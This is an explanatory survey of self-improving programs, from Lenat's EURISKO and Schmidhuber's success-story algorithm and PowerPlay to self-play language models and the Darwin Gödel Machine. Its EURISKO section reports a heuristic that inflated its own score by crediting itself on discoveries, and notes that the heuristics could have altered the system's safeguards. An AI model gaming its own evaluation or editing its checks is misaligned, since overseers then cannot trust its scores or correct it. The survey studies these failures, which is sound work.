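Lenat gives an example in *EURISKO*, where one heuristic was to generalise any operator that had often succeeded. Heuristic 12 had often succeeded, so EURISKO generalised it by replacing "and" with "or" in one of its conditions. The changed condition marked the heuristic as relevant more often, but it never really was. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited generalising that kind of condition at all. Most such rules are too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded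 the results. It eventually kept the rule about "and" and "or", along with a variant of the other. These rules are part of the improver because they restrict the changes that EURISKO later proposes to its own heuristics.

EURISKO's acceptance rule used a score called Worth, which ran from 0 to 1000. The program raised or lowered an item's Worth based on its record, including how much computing time the item had wasted and how many changes to it had proved fruitful.

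### The naval game and Lenat's part in it

EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet. A ship has about 50 design parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so no one could try every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered fleets, simulated battles between them, and looked for design rules that would have favoured the winner. If several rules fitted, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then simulated battles between them.

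After about 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most human entrants brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships and its opponent had 1. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules, but it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, partly because its more general heuristics still applied.

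Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough after the first hit left 100.

The simulated battles gave EURISKO one outside signal, since Lenat had encoded the rules that determined who won, and Lenat's own judgments gave it another. Each morning, after about 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the victory and EURISKO with 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Because he made some of the decisions about what to keep, the victories do not show what EURISKO would have kept without him.

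One EURISKO heuristic shows why an internal score needs protection. It quickly reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why it scored so well. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. This required no understanding of the scoring system. A program that generates many rules and keeps those with high scores will also keep any that happen to raise their own scores.

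The heuristics could access all of EURISKO's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard stored there. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code at a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify. In 2025, Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggested much the same remedy for their gates. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the need for robust internal evaluation as a continuing problem for today's agents.

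EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled its own operation, but Lenat reports that this always caused bugs. It had somewhat more success with small substitutions. Lenat wrote EURISKO in Lisp, which has a slow test for whether two structures have the same contents and a fast test for whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO detected that the fast test was a special case of the slow one and began swapping them in its own code. Most of the swaps were useless or harmful, but a few were improvements.

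Another of Lenat's experiments bears on Mahoney's comparison between programs that change their copies intelligently and programs that reproduce quickly with random errors. Lenat simulated competing animals whose offspring mutated. The animals made almost no progress with random mutation, but progressed rapidly when EURISKO learned which changes tended to go together and guided the mutations accordingly. A single generation could then produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. Lenat gives no figures for the comparison, and the simulation still selected the fittest animals in each generation.

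Other researchers can now check some of these claims. For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could run EURISKO, and he said he had kept no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how White_Flame found the files in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system in November 2023, after Lenat's death had made them accessible. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has published a copy that runs on a revived version of the original Lisp system. Someone could leave it running without the morning cull and compare the results with Lenat's.

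### Why such programs run out of steam

Lenat came to think that AM had worked largely because of a fortunate match between Lisp and mathematics. AM represented each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that an object was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Many useful mathematical ideas are only a line or two long in Lisp, so small changes to one often produced another. As AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful.

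Heuristics were worse from the start, because each had a condition and an action, and either could be more than a page of code. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that learning new heuristics turned out to be much harder than anyone had realised. Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. EURISKO also learned to add slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

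The same brittleness makes Core War programs evolve badly, and the remedy is also a better language. But people did most of the work on that language over six years. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) therefore argues that an observer's impression of novelty is not enough to show that a system has extended its own abilities. Researchers have to remove parts of the system and see whether the gains disappear.

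Even with the new language, EURISKO's results varied greatly between subjects. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of these was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored the area too thoroughly, or that he had organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. Haase, who reimplemented EURISKO at MIT, remarked in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM's early promise had not produced a generation of automated super-mathematicians.

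According to Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007), researchers had tried for half a century to build programs that learn and improve without limit, but each program had "run out of steam" at a low level. Some researchers concluded that the idea was a mistake, which they called the bootstrap fallacy. Hall thought that the evidence so far supported them, and that AM and EURISKO had come closest to being exceptions.

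He also gives a general argument for a limit. A program learns quickly only if it makes strong assumptions about what it is likely to find, but stronger assumptions restrict what it can learn and make it more likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. With weak assumptions, it has too many possibilities to search. Every discovery enlarges the search by providing more material to combine.

Hall nevertheless believes that unlimited improvement is possible. He argues that evolution faces the same growing search, and that if this were enough to halt improvement, evolution would have stopped at single-celled life. His main example is the scientific community. Individual scientists become set in their ways, but others start from different assumptions, and science as a whole has no obvious upper limit. He infers that a community of AIs, each about as capable as a research scientist, could keep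 improving.

These examples are better evidence for open systems than for closed ones. Scientists constantly measure the world, and an experiment can refute a theory that its whole field accepts. EURISKO's simulated battles were a small substitute for this, but Lenat observed that a program cannot learn more from a simulator than people put into it. For example, a program that starts from a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but not Einstein's.

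### The success-story algorithm

EURISKO judged a heuristic by a score that other heuristics could change. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a method that judges changes by how much reward the learner has collected since making them. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes and tests the method.

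The learner has a single life, and its clock never resets. It acts according to a policy, a set of probabilities for its possible actions, and some of those actions change the policy. Before each change, the learner saves the old values on a stack. From time to time, it checks the surviving changes, starting with the most recent. It calculates the average reward per unit of time since that change and compares it with the average since the surviving change before it, or over its whole life if the change is the oldest. If the first average is not higher, the learner restores the old values and checks the next change down.

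Suppose that at time 100 a learner has collected a total reward of 50. Two of its changes survive, one made at time 40, when the total was 16, and one made at time 80, when the total was 40.

| Period | Reward collected | Length | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 50 | 100 | 0.500 |
| Since the change at time 40 | 34 | 60 | 0.567 |
| Since the change at time 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.500 |

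The rate since time 80 is lower than the rate since time 40, so the learner undoes the later change. It keeps the earlier change because the rate since time 40, 0.567, is higher than the rate since the start, 0.500. If it had collected a reward of 14 after time 80 instead of 10, the rates since the start, time 40 and time 80 would have been 0.540, 0.633 and 0.700, and it would have kept both changes.

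If t is the present time, R(t) the total reward so far, and t₁, t₂, … the times of the surviving changes, every check leaves the learner with

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The reward counted since a change includes reward that later changes helped to earn, so the method can credit a change that only prepares for later ones. In Zhou and colleagues' example of the failing web searches, it would keep the agent's improved logs if the repair was made and began to increase the reward before the next check. If the check came first, the learner would probably discard the logs here too. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore let the policy influence when checks happen.

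Because the rates are noisy, a change can survive by luck. But it has to pass later checks too, whereas the gates that Gao and colleagues studied accept or reject each change only once. A drawback is that the learner can undo changes only in reverse order, so it cannot remove a bad old change without first removing every later one, including the good ones.

The learner decides which changes to keep, but people wrote the checking rule, which it cannot edit, and the reward comes from outside. This fits Mahoney's September wording better than his June wording.

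### What the experiments found

In one experiment, an agent had to find four goals in a maze of 23 by 23 squares, with three harder goals added later. It could tell only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether there was an opening to its left or right. Its programs consisted of instructions such as "go forward until there is an opening on the left, then turn left". The agent found these programs by Levin search, which tries many programs and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. Whenever a program reached a goal, the agent made that program's instructions more likely in future searches.

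| Learner | Total steps over the whole run | Steps in the last rounds with each set of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every change | 1,820,000 | 29,700 |
| Uses the success-story algorithm | 873,000 | 9,920 |
| Keeps every change, but starts afresh with each new set | 1,670,000 | 6,910 |
| Uses the algorithm and starts afresh with each new set | 1,050,000 | 6,230 |

Levin search without learning needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals once. The learner in the second row needed far fewer for its entire run and ended with only 63 policy changes still in force, compared with 996 for the learner that kept every change.

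The algorithm helped most after the fifth goal. The shortest program for reaching that goal made the agent favour instructions that were wrong for the sixth. When too much time passed without a new reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes that caused this preference, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner. The figures in the table use the best of the 95 learning rates the researchers tried for each method. The algorithm also made the choice of learning rate less important. With it, the agent solved every task at every learning rate, while the learner that carried all its changes forward failed at many of them.

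In that experiment, a fixed procedure proposed the changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues then made proposing changes part of the policy as well. The policy was a table of probabilities for writing short programs, whose instructions could add, subtract, multiply and copy numbers. Another instruction raised a chosen probability in the table by 15%, and another postponed the next check. The policy could therefore write programs that changed the policy, including its tendency to make such changes.

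The learner's task was to calculate x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. After about 100 million trials, it calculated the eighth power almost perfectly. Its program subtracted y from z, subtracted the result from x, and then squared the answer three times. The researchers estimated that random search would have taken about 10^17 trials. The learner had made about 500,000 changes to its policy, and about 200 of them were still in effect at the end.

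The system used the self-modifying instruction much more often soon after the start, and less often near the end, when it had little left to learn. The experiment does not establish that this was recursive self-improvement, although it looks like it. The researchers had arranged the tasks in order of difficulty, so a comparison with random search on the hardest task somewhat favors the system. They did not run a learner that had the same tasks and checks but could not change how it proposed changes. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much the system used self-modification to get better at self-modification.

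Some current research still lacks that comparison. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on robots in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*. They found studies of robots that improved their behaviour or their learning procedures, but none that isolated a gain due to recursion. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that he knew of no working software of this kind.

A small modern rerun, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, shows a weakness of the success-story algorithm. An agent learns to reach each corner of a 5 by 5 maze in turn, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes the changes. Over ten runs, the agent reached its goal in 83% of late attempts with the algorithm and 70% without it. An agent that forgot everything before each new corner succeeded every time. These tasks are so easy that earlier learning hurts more than it helps, so the result is weak evidence about harder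 ones.

The weakness appears when the task changes. Reward falls because the agent has not yet found the new goal, and the algorithm counts this against its most recent changes, even good ones. Without a safeguard, it undid almost all its changes during the first few attempts at each new task. The rerun therefore exempts each change from testing for its first 200 steps. Schmidhuber and colleagues had noted a related limit: if reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, it can satisfy the criterion only by keeping no changes. A simulated world that becomes harder as its agents improve could have the same effect.

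Schmidhuber later criticised how such learners propose changes. His *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes earlier attempts to make Levin search learn from experience as heuristic, suboptimal and prone to overfitting (fitting past tasks too closely).

### PowerPlay and tasks that the learner invents

All of these learners depend on a reward that somebody else defines. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, from 2011, does not need one, because it invents its own tasks. It searches for a new task together with a change to its problem solver, and accepts the pair if it meets three conditions:

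1. The old solver cannot do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

The search favours pairs that are quick to find and check. *Beyond Fixed Representations* counts PowerPlay among the important forerunners of open-ended AI because it does not assume a fixed set of tasks.

PowerPlay can run in a closed system, and it both proposes changes and decides which to keep. The designer supplies only the general rule that the set of solved tasks must grow. But a program can satisfy this rule without becoming more intelligent. Suppose the solver is a table of questions and answers. PowerPlay can invent the task "given 17, answer 4", add that line to the table, and meet all three conditions. It can repeat this until it runs out of memory, much as de Blanc's machines grow more complex by counting.

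Schmidhuber answers that PowerPlay also counts solving old tasks faster or with less code as progress, so replacing a thousand lines of the table with one general rule would qualify. Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tested the idea in *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (2013), using a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own activity back into itself. The network kept adding skills and often reused parts of old ones for new tasks. But the network invented these tasks itself, so a growing list of them does not show that it became better at anything else. An experimenter would need a separate observer's measure to find out.

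### Programs that build their own offspring

In ordinary genetic programming, which evolves programs instead of strings of numbers, the designer writes the procedures that mutate and combine parents. In Lee Spector's autoconstructive evolution, the parents construct their own children. He designed a language called Push, in which a program can handle code the way it handles numbers. A program can copy its own code, replace or rearrange parts of it, and leave the result as its child. Since the child inherits the code for producing offspring, that code can evolve too.

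The parent therefore proposes the changes, but the designer decides which children survive by testing every program on a problem and giving the better ones more chances to reproduce. Mahoney asked for the parent to make that decision instead.

A program with a good score can pass it on without risk by copying itself exactly, and such copies can take over a population and end its evolution. Spector's systems therefore include rules against exact copying. These rules are another part of the acceptance rule that the programs do not control. Spector, McPhee and colleagues wrote in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (2016) that earlier systems of this kind had not solved hard problems. Their own version had a stricter requirement that offspring vary, and it solved at least some hard problems.

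### Neural networks that change their own weights

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Normally a separate training procedure adjusts them. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022), Irie, Schlag and colleagues built a network layer that uses its weights to calculate changes to those same weights.

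For each input, the table produces an answer, a key, a query and a learning rate. The layer looks up what the table returns for the key and for the query, then changes the table so that the key's result moves towards the query's. Suppose the table returns 0.2 for the key and 0.8 for the query, the learning rate is 0.5, and the key has length 1. The updated table will return 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5 for the key. The updated table processes the next input, so it also produces the next key, query and learning rate.

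The layer performed competitively at learning to classify images from a few examples and at playing several video games. It applies every change it proposes, so it has no rule for deciding which changes to keep while it runs. Its ability to make useful changes comes from its starting weights, which the researchers found through ordinary training on tasks and scores they chose.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to remove this outer training in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022). Their networks also modify themselves, and those that earn more reward get more computing time. With this method, the networks learned simple gambling problems and a standard balancing task. The researchers no longer specify how to improve a network, but the reward still determines which networks continue to run, an arrangement similar to Avida's.

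In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues came closer to an improver that works on itself. A learned optimizer is a neural network that calculates how to adjust the weights of other networks. People usually train it with a conventional, hand-designed optimizer. Metz and colleagues instead started with a population of random learned optimizers and used them to train one another. Progress was slow at first because random optimizers are poor trainers, but it sped up as the optimizers became better at training one another.

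Here, unlike in the hill-climber with an adjustable step, a better improver does produce better improvers. But this also requires telling good optimizers from bad ones. Population-based training ranks them by how well they train networks on tasks that the researchers chose, and replaces weak ones with copies of stronger ones.

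## Contests between agents as a substitute for a test

Researchers chose the tasks used to rank the learned optimizers. Mahoney's chess duel was an attempt to let agents rank themselves instead. An agent makes a randomly changed copy of itself, and the two play chess after agreeing that the loser will die. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well, even though nobody outside the game has scored the players.

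Mahoney saw several flaws in this. The random change might produce a child that ignores the agreement and, for example, kills its opponent after losing its queen. The simulated world can enforce the rules, but then the designer controls part of the acceptance rule. The agents might also solve chess, perhaps by proving that perfect play always ends in a draw, and then no child could improve on its parent.

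He therefore considered a duel in which the agents make up the puzzles. The puzzles have to be easy to check but need not be hard to solve, such as finding x when A + x = B. He thought this might be simple enough to test in software, but he expected it to fail. On average, a randomly changed child is less intelligent than its parent, and he believed the contest would not detect intelligence well enough to make up for this.

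The puzzles in a duel can also be too hard to show which agent is better. If each agent asks the other to factor a product of two large primes, both will fail.

### How much ability a duel can detect

Mahoney put no numbers on his last objection. The calculation below is not his, and it assumes that a single number can describe ability.

Let d be the child's ability minus the parent's, with a mean of −m and a variance of s². Suppose the child wins with probability

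1/(1 + e^(−kd)),

where k measures how strongly the result depends on ability. Chess ratings use a curve of the same shape. According to *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of about 75%. With k = 1, one unit of ability is worth about 174 points.

If the child wins, the ability of the surviving line changes by d. If the parent wins, it stays the same. When kd is small, the child's chance of winning is roughly 1/2 + kd/4. Multiplying this by d and averaging gives

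expected change per duel ≈ −m/2 + k(s² + m²)/4.

The first term is the loss from letting half the children win regardless of merit. The second is the gain from better children winning more often. With s = 0.5 and k = 1, an average loss of m = 0.1 gives −0.05 + 0.065, a gain of about 0.015 per duel. With m = 0.2, the result is −0.1 + 0.0725, a loss of about 0.03. Of these two cases, Mahoney's objection is correct only in the second.

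Playing more games per duel has the same effect as raising k. The values in the next table come from the exact curve with m = 0.2 and an assumed normal distribution for d.

| How the duel picks the survivor | Average change in ability |
|---|---|
| One game | −0.032 |
| Best of three games | −0.004 |
| Best of five games | +0.014 |
| The better player always survives | +0.115 |

Five games are enough to turn the loss into a gain. But a random change can do more damage to a program that already plays well, so m will probably rise as the line improves. Duels of a fixed length would then stop producing gains, and the agents would need longer and longer duels to keep improving.

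Chess programmers deal with the same problem by playing many games. *Fishtest Mathematics*, from the open-source chess project Stockfish, describes the statistics behind the project's testing system. The system uses a sequential test, which keeps adding games until the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject a change.

A duel to the death also provides very little information for the resources it uses. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner gets one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions and cannot tell which of them mattered. Likewise, a chess program's elimination doesn't show which change made it lose.

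### Duels between close relatives

In the 1990s, Pollack and Blair used backgammon to try something close to Mahoney's duel. Their player was a neural network with about 4,000 weights, all zero at the start. The current champion repeatedly played a slightly mutated challenger, and if the challenger won, the champion's weights were changed. They were surprised at how well this worked, and looked for an explanation in the peculiar dynamics of backgammon. The network still played far worse than TD-Gammon, the earlier program that had inspired the experiment.

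The same approach failed in Tron, a game in which players leave walls behind them and try not to crash. Brandeis University's *Hill Climbing* describes how a player that started blank competed in tournaments with its mutated descendants, and each winner became the parent of the next generation. The method did not find general strategies. For example, one resulting player survived for a long time only if its opponent also played to survive. Beating a close relative did not show how a player would do against a very different strategy. More games per duel would not fix this, because they would only show more reliably which of the two relatives was better against the other.

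### Opponents that supply the test cases

An opponent can also be useful if it looks for weaknesses instead of playing the same game. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used this method to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order.

A sorting network can sort any three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again, swapping each pair that is out of order. Without the last comparison, it still sorts 1, 3, 2 correctly but turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, so only some test cases reveal the flaw.

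Hillis wanted a network that sorts 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The best known network used 60. He evolved populations of 65,536 networks, scored each one by the share of test cases it sorted correctly, and let the better half reproduce. After a few generations, most networks passed most tests, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. The best network he found this way used 65 comparisons.

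He then added a second population, the "parasites", each consisting of 10 to 20 test cases. A parasite scored a point for every case that the network at its location failed to sort. Whenever networks with a particular flaw became common, parasites that exploited it had an advantage, which favoured networks without the flaw. Runs with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with parasites kept changing even after tens of thousands. The best result fell to 61 comparisons.

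The parasites supplied the test cases in place of Hillis, but he still defined correct sorting and rewarded parasites for finding errors. He also gave the first networks the 32 comparisons with which most of the best known designs begin, so evolution had to find only the rest. Because he set a minimum length of 60 comparisons, evolution could at best have matched the record.

### Cycles and Core War

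When strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a long series of winners may make no overall progress. A child that plays paper beats a parent that plays rock, a grandchild that plays scissors beats the child, and a great-grandchild that plays rock beats the grandchild. The better player won each duel, but the great-grandchild plays the same move as the original parent. The calculation above cannot represent this because it ranks all players on a single scale.

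In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured such cycles in Core War, the game that Mahoney had suggested as a setting for self-improvement. GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, wrote and altered the programs. At each time step, the programs still running split a fixed amount of credit equally. For example, if a battle between two programs is worth two units in total and one program crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 units and the other gets 0.5.

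The first experiment evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Programs that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average. After evolution, 96.3% of the human programs lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but each evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average. Most had specialised in beating the opponent they evolved against.

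In the main experiment, the opponents changed each round. Each of the 96 runs started with a different human-written program. In every round, a new program evolved against the winners of earlier rounds, then joined them as an opponent for the next round. The researchers also tested each winner against 317 human-written programs, but these results did not affect the evolution. The share of human-written programs that the winners could beat or tie rose over the rounds, and one evolved program beat about 80% of them.

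When new programs faced up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%. However, the winners became more general even when each faced only its immediate predecessor, so cycles do not necessarily prevent progress. In Mahoney's duel, a child faces only its parent, so keeping copies of dead ancestors as opponents would be a simple improvement.

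The arms race slowed over time. Each new winner made up a smaller share of the opposition, so the pressure to change fell, and winners in different runs came to behave more alike. The language model that proposed the changes stayed the same throughout. It also drew on knowledge from its training on human text, which a toy world built from scratch would not have.

### Environments that change with the agents

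In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue that competition at a fixed task, such as Go, will never produce a general intelligence that can also write poetry or invent mathematics. They conclude that the environment, and eventually the reward, must change too. In POET, simulated two-legged walkers evolve along with the obstacle courses they cross.

1. The system starts with flat ground and a walker controlled by a random neural network.
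2. It makes altered copies of courses that their walkers can already cross reasonably well. The changes affect gaps, stumps, steps and the roughness of the ground.
3. It keeps new courses on which the inherited walker scores between 50 and 300, and favours the most novel ones.
4. It trains each walker on its own course.
5. It regularly tries walkers on other courses and replaces the local walker if a visitor does better.

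A walker is rewarded mainly for moving forward, with small penalties for tilting and using its motors and a penalty of 100 for falling. It solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

To test whether the changing courses mattered, the researchers trained new walkers directly on three courses that POET had solved. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, since standing still avoided the penalty for falling. Training on a sequence of gradually harder courses leading straight to the target also failed for most of the more difficult targets, even with the same amount of training as POET. These comparisons somewhat favour POET because they include only courses it had solved.

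The transfers in step 5 were essential. When the researchers turned them off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category. In one case, a walker on flat ground moved in a crouch. Its copy on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and then replaced the original on the flat course. With further training, the copy scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the crouching walker.

POET can find useful intermediate tasks that a person might not think of, but the designers supplied the reward, the limits on difficulty and the five features that could vary. Its walkers could become very good only at crossing rough ground. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which describes a later version, reports that the original had difficulty balancing creativity with optimization.

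### Models that set and solve their own problems

Computer programs allow a much wider range of challenges than obstacle courses. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on problems it wrote itself, much as in Mahoney's puzzle duel. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input. As solver, the same model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

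Before accepting a problem, the system runs the program in Python. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. Python's output becomes the correct answer, and Python also checks the solver's work. The solver gets a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward is

1 − (share of attempts that succeed),

or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.75. The rule removes any advantage from puzzles that are impossible for the solver, such as factoring enormous numbers.

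| Size of model | Average score before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The scores come from standard coding and mathematics tests that were not part of the training. Mathematics scores improved most. The 7-billion-parameter model's average in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Skill at self-made puzzles can therefore carry over to other kinds of problems. The backgammon and Core War experiments did not test for this.

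This comes close to Mahoney's September wording. The only problem people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. But the model had already learned from a large amount of human text, and people wrote the rewards and the training procedure.

It is important that Python checks the answers. In R-Zero, a related system, one copy of a model sets problems for another, and the most common answer among the solver's attempts counts as correct. The agents therefore control more of the test, but if most attempts make the same mistake, training reinforces it. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero stops improving after a few iterations. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that this kind of self-play works very well when a program can check the answers. It also cites a study that found that collapse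 is the default outcome when nothing ties the reward to reality or filters the training data.

Other systems also use outside checks. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model invent planning problems, which conventional optimization software such as Gurobi then solves independently. *CompassPlay* (2026) still uses Python for checking but rewards the proposer for problems that change the solver in a useful direction, which it defines using the correct solutions to 32 mathematics problems from an existing collection. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) goes further by letting the proposer create part of the test. The proposer explores an environment, then produces a task and the material for checking whether the environment ends in the right state.

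A reliable judge does not ensure that the problems are worth solving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One model tried to prove a fixed set of 3,323 mathematics problems, while another wrote easier practice problems related to those still unsolved. A third, the Guide, scored the practice problems for relevance and clarity. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

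| How the system chose practice problems | Result on the target problems |
|---|---|
| Problem-writer learns, with the Guide | Best; projected to level off at 67.1% solved |
| Problem-writer learns, without the Guide | Projected to level off at 65.5% |
| Problem-writer never learns | Worse than both, but better than no practice problems |
| Problem-writer learns, but sees no targets and has no Guide | No better than no practice problems |

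Without the Guide, the problem-writer learned to produce long, convoluted statements that joined many alternatives with "or". These were suitably difficult but taught the solver little. The gain from the Guide is modest, given that the projections can vary by about 1.1 points. With the Guide, the small model eventually solved more of the targets than a model almost a hundred times its size did with four attempts at each.

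The third row of the table shows that the solver did better when the problem-writer could learn too. This bears directly on recursive self-improvement, because the problem-writer influences how the solver changes and is therefore part of the improver. The success-story experiments lacked this kind of comparison. The last row shows that the improver also needed targets. Without them, the problem-writer still found many problems that were hard for the solver, but these did not help with the problems people cared about. The researchers had also refined the Guide's instructions by reading generated problems and identifying their flaws.

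### What the opponent replaces and what the designer still supplies

An opponent can set the difficulty of a test. It can also choose the test cases, as Hillis's parasites did, or write whole problems, as in Absolute Zero. The designer then does not have to know in advance how good the agents will become, and the test can still separate better agents from worse ones after they have all improved.

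The designer still supplies the rules for winning. In chess, these rules limit improvement to one game. Python is far less restrictive because its programs can express any computation, but it only determines whether an answer is correct, not whether the problem was worth solving. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let learned evaluators change during the search, so part of the standard for winning can change too.

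Mahoney's duel therefore removes the external score, but the designer still chooses the contest. It also doesn't meet his requirement of sole parental authority, since the result of the game determines whether the child lives. A program can win every contest described here without being any better at producing successors. Selecting for that ability would require scoring agents by how well their descendants perform.

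## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code without a score

A program built around a language model can prompt the model to write a better version of that program. Such systems usually change only the scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model, and leave the model's weights fixed. The agent can read its whole source code, identify problems in it and rewrite it, which is much closer to what Mahoney described than flipping bits at random. Most of these systems still use results on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) to choose which versions produce new ones, but two systems from 2026 do not.

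### Agents that a benchmark selects

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They called this program an improver. Since the improver is also a piece of code, they then gave it to itself. The improver after round t is

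Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L),

where L is the language model and û scores an improver by the quality of the solutions it produces on other tasks. The old improver appears twice because it is both the tool and the material.

Those tasks involved working out a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples that were sometimes wrong. Average scores rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-4 also produced an improver that beat the original on five tasks outside its training, raising the score on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, from 21.2% to 75.1%. Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the model never changes. They also point out that an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at improving itself.

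The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses test results instead of the proofs that the original Gödel machine required. It starts with a simple coding agent that can run shell commands and edit files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one as a parent, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent analyses logs of its benchmark attempts, chooses a feature to add, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

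After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the system removed on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0 | 14.0 |
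| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the first agent made every change, scores rose early and then tapered off. Removing the archive hurt performance even more, because one poor change then hampered all later ones. The best agent's ancestry included two changes that lowered the score.

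The Polyglot figures also show how selection inflates a score. They come from the 50 tasks that guided the search. The best agent solved 38.0% of those tasks but 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent's score was nearly the same on both.

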